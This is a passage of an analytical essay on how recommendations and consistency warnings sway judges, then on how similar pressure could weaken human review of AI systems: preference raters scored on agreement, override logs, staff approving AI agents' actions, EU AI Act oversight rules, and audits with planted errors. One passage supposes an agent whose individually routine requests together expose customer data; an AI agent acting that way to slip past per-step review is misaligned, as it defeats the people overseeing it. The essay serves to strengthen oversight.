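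In 2011 Kentucky began giving bail judges recommendations without changing how it measured risk, which makes it possible to test whether a recommendation influences judges beyond informing them of the risk. The state had used some form of pretrial risk assessment since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer described the defendant and the alleged offence to a judge over the phone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, but the judge heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everybody at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases, and made no recommendation for the rest.

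In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. If recommendations only gave judges information, the law should have had no effect, because the risk level was already available. But release without money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones.

Some of that rise could have come from the risk levels, because the same law required judges to consider them. To estimate how often judges had considered them before the law, Albright compared the jump in decisions before and after it at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The comparison suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. With this taken into account, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30%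 to 40% in cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily have seen without the software that they were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. If a defendant committed a crime after release, the judge could point to the legislature. In the model, if this halves the judge's penalty for a harmful release from 1 to 0.5, the limit rises from 0.5 to 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The judge then releases people who would previously have seemed too risky.

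Penalties for departing from a recommendation and protection from blame for following it both encourage people to heed consistency warnings, but removing the penalty would leave the protection in place. If a court stopped questioning judges about their departures, a judge who imposed the usual 36 months would still have an easier defence than one who imposed 18.

The Kentucky results show that recommendations influence judges by more than conveying a risk level, but they don't establish that judges were avoiding blame. The recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have felt they ought to respect it. Others may have gone along with the default. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

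A mistaken recommendation can influence a decision as much as a correct one. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used calculation mistakes in American sentencing guidelines to isolate the effect of the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges imposed.

Even so, Kentucky's judges rejected lenient recommendations very often. Before the law, only 32% of defendants got lenient bail, so raising that share by half would still leave about half of defendants with money bail or in detention. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. This is consistent with Albright, who measured bail decisions rather than incarceration. Some defendants can pay money bail and go home,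 so a fall in money bail may not reduce incarceration much.

### Two kinds of recommendation in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing guidelines give a range for each felony case, and a judge who goes outside it must justify the sentence in writing. In 2002 the state added a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, and recommended that judges divert the roughly one quarter with the lowest scores to probation or a shorter jail term. Both diversion and the ordinary sentence counted as complying with the guidelines, so judges could ignore the risk score without giving a reason.

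Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, report that judges complied with the guidelines about 80% of the time but diverted fewer than half of the people whom the risk tool recommended for diversion. We would expect this difference if *k* matters. But the comparison is far from a clean test, because landing within a range is easier than choosing one particular option, and the guidelines may be closer to what judges want. Prosecutors also had a large influence on the sentences, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas.

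The history of the guidelines suggests that a formal career risk can matter less than one might expect. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint a judge, and in 2009 compliance with the guidelines became an official part of that evaluation. Compliance stayed at about 80%, where it had been since 2000. Perhaps the judges who departed from the guidelines had good reasons and little fear of losing their posts, or perhaps they had always assumed the legislature was paying attention.

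The diversion recommendation had some influence. Defendants who scored just low enough to receive it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But sentences for higher-risk defendants went up, so the total number of people behind bars didn't fall. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

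Many of the departures favored young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the systematic departures suggest judges had objectives other than the algorithm's. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less blameworthy hasn't made a prediction error, and a tool that measures only risk can't show whether the judge is right. Less admirably, judges were also more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

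Results from a separate tool for sex offenders give some support to Albright's idea of a shield. The tool was supposed to lengthen sentences for dangerous offenders, and it could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score. But sentences for rape fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they had previously considered too dangerous. They can't rule out that the scores instead changed judges' beliefs about the risk.

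### A randomised trial with one judge

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to find comparison groups afterwards. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received risk assessments in randomly chosen cases. For *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had court staff calculate the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, for every arrested person. The judge received the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

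In the preliminary results, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge released people on a signed promise to return in 74.4% of cases with the assessment and 74.8% without it. The average might hide small changes in opposite directions. With the assessment, the share rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men, though Imai and colleagues consider this difference between the sexes only suggestive.

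Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions in this trial matched the recommendation 70% of the time. The assessment made almost no difference to the decisions, so most of that agreement can't have been deference, as the judge would have made the same choices without it. Shanghai's figures on how often judges accept AI-supported recommendations may also include choices the judges would have made anyway.

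Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial was randomized across cases but included only one judge. They also argue that a judge who sees scores in only half of the cases may ignore them altogether to treat all defendants the same way. If so, the experiment's design helped produce the result, and a court that showed the scores in every case might see a larger effect.

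From this trial and other research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is no sign of judges relying on them too much. In one laboratory study they review, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. However, a meta-analysis they cite of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. That would be a sizable drop, for example from an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. They discount this result because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. This is reasonable, but it means their conclusion rests on a few good studies of a few tools.

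### Scores in college admissions

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model. This let the researchers measure the effect of showing officers the higher of two defensible scores instead of the lower one, without knowingly giving anybody a less accurate score.

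Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be random. The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed were admitted, so an effect of one point would still improve their chances by roughly a quarter.

The results by size of disagreement are harder to read because the paper's table subtracts the admission rates in the wrong order where the first model gave the higher score, which reverses the sign of those results. With the order corrected, applicants whose scores differed by three points were admitted more often when officers saw the higher score, by about 2.4 percentage points on average. Applicants whose scores differed by five points were admitted less often when officers saw the higher score, although there were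 only 462 of them. Neither the published nor the corrected results show officers responding more strongly as the gap grows, which supports the main conclusion.

The officers had no personal reason to follow the score. The university presented it as a rough signal to help them allocate their attention, not as a recommendation, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. In the model's terms, Δ and *k* were both close to zero. The model would predict the officers' weak response, but the experiment didn't vary the cost of disagreement, so it can't show that the absence of a cost caused that response. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or used them but sensibly ignored small differences. Either way, the experiment is evidence against the idea that any number on a screen will sway busy, experienced professionals.

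### Why American judges override the tools

The American judges could easily override a recommendation. The judge in Dane County could ignore it, Virginia's judges could pass over a diversion recommendation without comment, and Kentucky's judges needed only a couple of words. They had little reason to give in compared with a judge who has to satisfy a superior before issuing a judgment. The election study is the best evidence that personal risk matters, because the same judges followed detention recommendations more often when a mistake became more dangerous for them.

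The direction of the advice may be just as important. In Kentucky and Virginia, the recommendations mostly favored leniency. A judge who rejects such advice chooses the harsher option, which is safer for the judge because a mistake is unlikely to be discovered. The judge therefore risks little by departing from the advice, however closely the public watches the courts. A judge who ignores a warning that an 18-month sentence is too short risks a mistake that the public can see. Frequent overrides of lenient recommendations in the United States are therefore weak evidence that judges would resist warnings against leniency.

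The treatment of young defendants in Virginia shows that penalties can't be the whole explanation. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting judges from two states, who thought aloud as they decided hypothetical bail cases with the Public Safety Assessment. Most cared more about the charge and the defendant's record than about the scores. One never looked at the recommendations in court and considered the tool "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases". Another followed the recommendation when it was close to his or her own view, "for purposes of consistency", and so had accepted consistency as a reason in itself, without any threat.

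Judges were officially free to disagree with the tool, but a third judge reported that trainers had asked participants to follow its recommendations so that researchers could evaluate it. An informal request like this can create a cost that doesn't appear in the rules, so written policy is a poor guide to the size of Δ. Eight judges are too few to show how common any of these attitudes are.

Some people keep departing from the norm even when doing so is burdensome. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They evidently had enough other information to notice a problem and enough confidence to ask for approval. The result shows that people can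 still exercise independent judgment when a superior is involved, but not how many correct overrides the staff gave up because of the approval rule.

### Saying nothing when the software is unsure

McLaughlin and Spiess assume the software's designer can't remove the penalty, and ask what the software should do instead. Their main answer is that it should sometimes give no recommendation. In the example where the judge and the software each have half of the evidence, the software could recommend release when its number is in the lowest third, detention when it is in the highest third, and otherwise give a neutral "don't know". If the neutral message carries no penalty and both costs are 1, the judge's error rates are as follows.

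| What the software does | Errors without a penalty | Errors with Δ = 2 for harmful releases against advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 25% | 25% |
| Always recommends release or detention | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Recommends only outside the middle third | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from giving the judge more information, since there are three possible messages instead of two. But silence also reduces the harm from the penalty, from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7, because the judge faces the penalty in fewer cases. The software can do slightly better by recommending detention in fewer than a third of cases, because the judge follows that advice too readily.

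Withholding a precise risk score deprives the judge of information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can still improve decisions if the penalty for departing from the norm is large enough and the software withholds only scores near the middle, which would have helped the judge little.

Most cases already get no consistency warning. However, a large gap between the draft and the typical outcome doesn't mean that the software's estimate of the typical outcome is certain, as the wide range of sentences in Bai's traffic cases shows. A threshold based on the model would use the gap divided by the spread of sentences in similar cases, much as Wu Yuhao's *z*-scores do with judges' averages.

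With a threshold of 2, a gap of 18 months would set off a warning if sentences in similar cases had a standard deviation of 6 months (18 / 6 = 3), but not if it were 15 months (18 / 15 = 1.2). The software also shouldn't issue a warning when it has found only a handful of comparable cases, since it can't estimate the typical outcome or the spread from so few.

The model also gives a reason to use different thresholds for lenient and harsh drafts. If judges risk more by ignoring a warning about leniency, they will obey such warnings too often, so the court should send fewer of them. It might warn about draft sentences at least 12 months above the typical outcome, but about lenient ones only when they are at least 24 months below it. A court that worries about lenient judges would probably want the reverse.

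Withholding a warning works only if judges understand what its absence means. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge treats a withheld score as a sign of medium risk, but a judge who sees no consistency warning may assume the draft is normal. The software would need to distinguish "this sentence is within the usual range" from "there are too few similar cases to compare". The court would also have to keep the second message out of the judge's appraisal, or that message would become another kind of warning.

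A court that runs its own warning system has a simpler remedy than the designers in the model. It sets much of the penalty itself, so it can reduce that penalty by no longer sending the warnings to superiors. Withholding uncertain warnings helps only when the software can detect the uncertainty, and in the fraud case it probably couldn't. With no field for early repayment, it would find many apparently similar frauds with sentences close to 36 months and send a warning rated as high-confidence.

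## Warnings to people who review AI systems

A judge works out a sentence from the file before receiving a consistency warning, but a person who reviews an AI system usually starts with the system's answer. Any disagreement is therefore a departure from that answer, even before a warning appears. A comparison with other reviewers can add to the pressure to agree. If most reviewers accept nearly everything the AI produces, telling a reviewer that they reject far more than their colleagues means much the same as telling them to agree with the AI more often.

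Such comparisons could reach people who rate outputs to train AI models, professionals who work with AI advice, and staff who approve the actions of AI agents. There is less evidence about these reviewers than about judges, and most claims about how the comparisons affect their judgment are inferences from courts and laboratory experiments.

### Raters scored on agreement

Developers train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators typically choose the better of two outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce what people favour. These choices often have no answer key, so companies commonly check quality by giving several annotators the same pair and comparing their answers. A company can then withhold a bonus or further work from annotators who often disagree with the majority.

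This can produce conformity even if raters never see each other's answers. Suppose three people rate each pair and the company pays a bonus to those in the majority. One rater prefers reply B because reply A contains a subtle factual error, but expects each of the others to miss the error and choose A with a probability of 80%. If the others choose independently, the rater's chances of a bonus are:

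answering B: 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

answering A: 1 − 0.2² = 0.96

The rater does best by predicting the other raters' answers instead of judging the replies. If the rater answers A, the panel is unanimous 64% of the time, and the developer may treat that agreement as a confident judgment that A is better.

The company still has a good reason to measure agreement over many pairs, because it is a good way to find careless raters. Someone who clicks at random will agree with the other raters' majority on about 50 of 100 pairs, while a careful rater might agree on 85. Random clicking would almost never produce a score that high. However, agreement is a poor way to decide who was right about one pair. A company could therefore use agreement to remove random clickers and keep the remaining raters' disagreements in the data.

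The calculation shows what such a bonus rewards, but not how many raters respond to it. Studies of Chinese judges can't answer that question, because judges and raters do such different work.

### Professionals whose overrides go into a log

An override is a decision to reject an AI system's recommendation. A log of overrides is useful for finding faults in the AI. For example, if doctors in a hospital reject 40% of one type of alert, that alert may be faulty. But the hospital can also sort the log by name to see which doctors disagree with the AI most.

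*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a detailed system of this kind for medicine, finance, law and public administration. The system would reduce every exchange between an expert and an AI to eight fields, including the AI's conclusion, its reasons, and whether the expert overrode it. A second language model would score how well the conclusion fits the institution's policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons.

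In a hypothetical mortgage case, the AI recommends rejecting an applicant because of a short employment history. The second model finds that this conclusion fits the lending policy, but it gives the evidence for the reason a low score, which flags the output. The loan officer overrides the recommendation and explains that the applicant has recovered since a past bankruptcy. The AI then recommends conditional approval.

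Here the score makes it easier for the officer to disagree with the AI. If the second model had rated the original advice highly, the officer would have been overriding a recommendation recorded in the log as sound. The scores rate the AI rather than the officer, so they are not consistency warnings, but an institution could create such warnings by counting how often each officer rejects highly rated advice.

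Tempest-Walters acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular, and that the scores can mislead when a policy is out of date or the evidence is incomplete. In a small test on published conversations, the judging model reproduced its own scores on a second run. This is evidence that the scores are stable, but a model can repeat a mistake. The paper sets out a concept and leaves larger tests to future work, so it provides no evidence about how experts would react.

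*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. An AI tool marks possible bleeding on a brain scan, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Oversight software records the diagnoses for audit or flags possible mistakes, and a senior radiologist checks them. This resembles the Chinese systems that alert a judge's superior, except that a later scan or operation may show whether the patient was bleeding. The senior radiologist can then compare the diagnosis with the patient's condition instead of with what colleagues usually decide.

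Neither publication reports a working system that warns reviewers about their overrides. At the American child welfare hotline, disagreeing with the tool is documented to have required an extra step, a supervisor's approval, but this did not involve comparing staff with their colleagues.

### Staff who approve an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks such as editing files or sending payments, and may ask a person for permission before a risky step. Approval takes one click, whereas a refusal stops the work and may lead somebody to ask why. Refusing therefore places a personal burden on the reviewer, the *k* of the earlier model, even if nobody sends a warning. A dashboard showing that one employee refuses 12% of requests while the team average is 3% would increase that burden. This example is invented, but a company could easily build such a dashboard from its permission log.

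Finding comparable cases may be harder for agents' requests than for sentences. Gaube and colleagues list agents that act autonomously over several steps as a new challenge for oversight. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer database to a backup server, and an hour later asks to give an outside contractor access to that server. Employees approve both kinds of request almost every time, but together the two steps expose the customers' data. If the software compares requests one at a time, an employee who refuses the second looks like an outlier. Comparing whole sequences would help, but long sequences have few close past matches.

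### Fewer mistakes but more missed errors

The following figures are illustrative. An AI produces 100 outputs, of which 5 are wrong. An independent reviewer catches 4 of the errors but also rejects an average of 9.5 of the 95 good outputs (10%). The organisation then introduces warnings that make the reviewer drop half of all objections, whether right or wrong. The last column gives a missed error ten times the weight of a wrongful rejection.

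| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected | Total mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Drops half of all objections | 2 | 3 | 4.75 | 7.75 | 34.75 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

An organisation that counts mistakes will think the warnings have worked, because the total falls from 10.5 to 7.75. A reviewer who approves everything would lower the total further. Agreement with the AI also rises down the table, from 86.5% to 93.25% and then 100%, while the cost rises from 19.5 to 50.

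Whether the warnings do net harm depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a wrongful rejection. The warnings add 2 missed errors and remove 4.75 wrongful rejections, so they do net harm only if a missed error is more than 4.75 / 2 = 2.375 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If the AI suggests titles for photographs, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, and the warnings do more good than harm. If it reads brain scans, a missed error is usually far worse, so the warnings may do net harm.

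Warnings that discouraged mainly the mistaken objections would do better. If reviewers drop a share *a* of their correct objections and a share *b* of their mistaken ones, then with the ten-to-one weighting:

change in cost = 10 × 4*a* − 9.5*b* = 40*a* − 9.5*b*

The cost falls only if *b* is more than about 4.2 times *a*. The online workers who consulted panels of AI advisers gave up right and wrong answers at nearly equal rates, a ratio of about 1. Doctors who received Medicare's letters reduced doubtful prescriptions about three times as much as justified ones. That ratio is much better but still below 4.2. These were different tasks, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

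A more accurate AI makes the problem harder to see. Suppose it makes 1 error in 100 outputs, and the same reviewer, on average, catches 0.8 of an error and rejects 9.9 good outputs. More than 92% of the reviewer's objections are now mistaken, so a manager has an even stronger argument for discouraging them. With the ten-to-one weighting, the warnings would reduce the total harm. But if a missed error is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the warnings raise the total harm from 29.9 to about 65. The manager can't tell from the rate of agreement which situation applies.

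### The duty of human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many in employment, education, credit and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

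A consistency warning doesn't take away any of these powers. If the warning is part of the high-risk system, it is presumably also an output that the reviewer must be able to disregard. But a reviewer who can press "override" may still avoid doing so because a supervisor reads the list of overrides. Article 14 mainly covers how the provider designs and supplies the system, while the reviewer's employer decides what happens after an override. The Act separately requires employers and other users of high-risk systems to give overseers the authority and support they need. That could be an argument against punishing honest disagreement, but it doesn't expressly ban comparing reviewers.

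Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The flight simulator experiments suggest that reminding people to check is weak protection against it.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. Separate checks matter because a second person who copies the first adds no protection.

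These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite late technical standards as one reason for the changes. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

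The amendment also softens the Act's general duty on training. The original law required providers and users of AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to support its development.

### When a comparison tool escapes the high-risk rules

Article 6(3)(c) can exempt a tool that detects "deviations from prior decision-making patterns". The tool must not be meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. An exempt tool doesn't have to meet the requirements of Article 14, so software that pressures human overseers could fall outside the rules meant to protect oversight.

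The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Under the original text of the Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the provider had to document its reasoning before putting the tool on the market and also had a registration duty. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by adding a human to the process.

The exemption also doesn't apply if the comparison tool is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence individual decisions. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and adds a feature that warns recruiters when they reject highly ranked applicants more often than usual. The company can't treat the warning as a separate, harmless tool, because the ranking and the warning together influence the same hiring decision. The European Commission applies the same principle to agents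 that coordinate linked actions.

Profiling always rules out the exemption. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the draft's examples include performance at work. Ranking reviewers by override rate would probably count as profiling. A system that does this could also be high-risk in its own right, since the Act's list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

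Recital 53's example of a check on a teacher's grading comes close to this limit, because a named teacher's grading pattern is personal data. The draft guidelines distinguish such cases largely by purpose. Software keeps the exemption if it looks for inconsistent grades so that someone can review them, but loses it if it evaluates the teacher. The same log could serve either purpose, so the distinction depends on schools and employers keeping the results out of staff appraisals.

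### A warning before the decision is final

A warning that arrives before a decision is final could still concern a "previously completed human assessment", because the phrase refers to the assessment, which a person can finish while the official decision is still pending. One of the European Commission's examples supports this reading. In it, software looks for deviations in recruiters' decisions before recruitment is complete. The Commission accepts that this use could fall under Article 6(3)(c), and denies the exemption only because the software also profiles the recruiters.

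However, the draft guidelines treat an assessment as complete only after "all necessary steps in the evaluation process". If a reviewer has to answer a warning before an objection counts, answering it is arguably one of those steps. A pop-up that interrupts a reviewer who clicks "reject", or a system that holds a judge's draft until the head of division accepts an explanation, would then act before the assessment is complete and fail the condition. A tool would have a stronger case for meeting the condition if it let the reviewer record a final view and then passed any discrepancy to someone who re-examined the evidence. This seems the most natural reading of the guidelines, but the point is unsettled.

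The guidelines may also change. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

A neighbouring exemption covers tools that improve finished human work, and it allows a different kind of warning. The European Commission's example is software that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft appears not to address. The software must not suggest answers or assess credibility. A recommendation to replace 18 months with 36 wouldn't qualify, because an improvement must not change anyone's legal position.

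Unlike a consistency warning, this check could alert a judge in the fraud case who had overlooked the repayment receipts and drafted the usual 36 months. It would not show a number that might act as an anchor, or report what other judges had done. However, the Commission offers it as a legal example, not as a product with test results.

### Auditing agreement and planting known errors

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the system's advice mainly addresses anchoring, while withholding uncertain advice limits the penalty for departing from it. Some other safeguards can help regardless of why reviewers give in.

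One option is to audit agreements as well as objections. In the worked example, the warned reviewer accepts 93.25 outputs, including 3 errors. An auditor who examines only objections will never find those errors. Auditing only objections also makes agreement the safe choice, because nobody will question it. Checking the same random share of both would remove that difference in scrutiny. The auditor should form a view before seeing the reviewer's answer, or the audit may repeat the reviewer's deference.

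Random audits require large samples when errors are rare. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from about 1.2% without warnings to 3.2% with them. The organisation would need to audit about 800 accepted outputs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Gaube and colleagues' radiology example includes an audit by a senior colleague, but it is an illustration and doesn't measure how well audits protect independent judgment.

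Planting known errors among the real outputs is much more efficient. The reviewer in the example catches 80% of errors without warnings and 40% with them. Fewer than 25 planted errors in each period would give the same 80% chance of detecting this drop. Airport security uses a version of this method, in which software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone must remove them before they cause harm. For an agent, a planted error could be a request to delete files that exist only in a test environment. If errors become noticeably more common, reviewers may pay more attention than usual, and the test will overestimate how many real errors they catch. The organisation also needs some outputs it knows to be good, since a reviewer who rejects everything would find every planted error.

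The flight simulator study and the study of AI advisers both used cases where the machine was wrong and the researchers knew the right answer. They show that researchers can use known errors to measure how much people rely on a machine. Neither study tested whether planting errors in everyday work makes reviewers more independent.

### What superiors see and what reviewers are scored on

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with anonymous students and the study of bail judges facing elections indirectly support hiding individual warnings from reviewers' superiors. Neither study involved consistency warnings, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

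Superiors still need a way to find careless reviewers. Instead of a list of disagreements, they could receive the results of audits and planted errors, which show whether a reviewer was right. They could also see override rates for a whole team. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight of patterns over days or weeks, and the second kind can use aggregate data. A sudden rise in overrides might reveal a fault in the AI without identifying anyone, unless the team is very small.

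A more direct change is to score reviewers on the errors they catch. This fits the definition of Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The score must also count wrongful rejections. With the weights from the worked example, a reviewer could earn 10 points for each error caught and lose 1 for each good output rejected:

independent reviewer: 10 × 4 − 9.5 = 30.5

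reviewer who drops half of all objections: 10 × 2 − 4.75 = 15.25

reviewer who approves everything: 0

reviewer who rejects everything: 10 × 5 − 95 = −45

This ranks reviewers by the harm they cause, whereas a score for agreement puts the reviewer who approves everything at the top. It works only where the organisation can find out which outputs were wrong, through later events, audits or planted errors. That is often possible for computer code or brain scans, but much harder for criminal sentences or the preferences of people who rate chatbot replies.

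Rewards for catching errors should probably go to individuals. A team bonus could backfire by making reviewers less willing to object alone, as the group prize did to participants in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.
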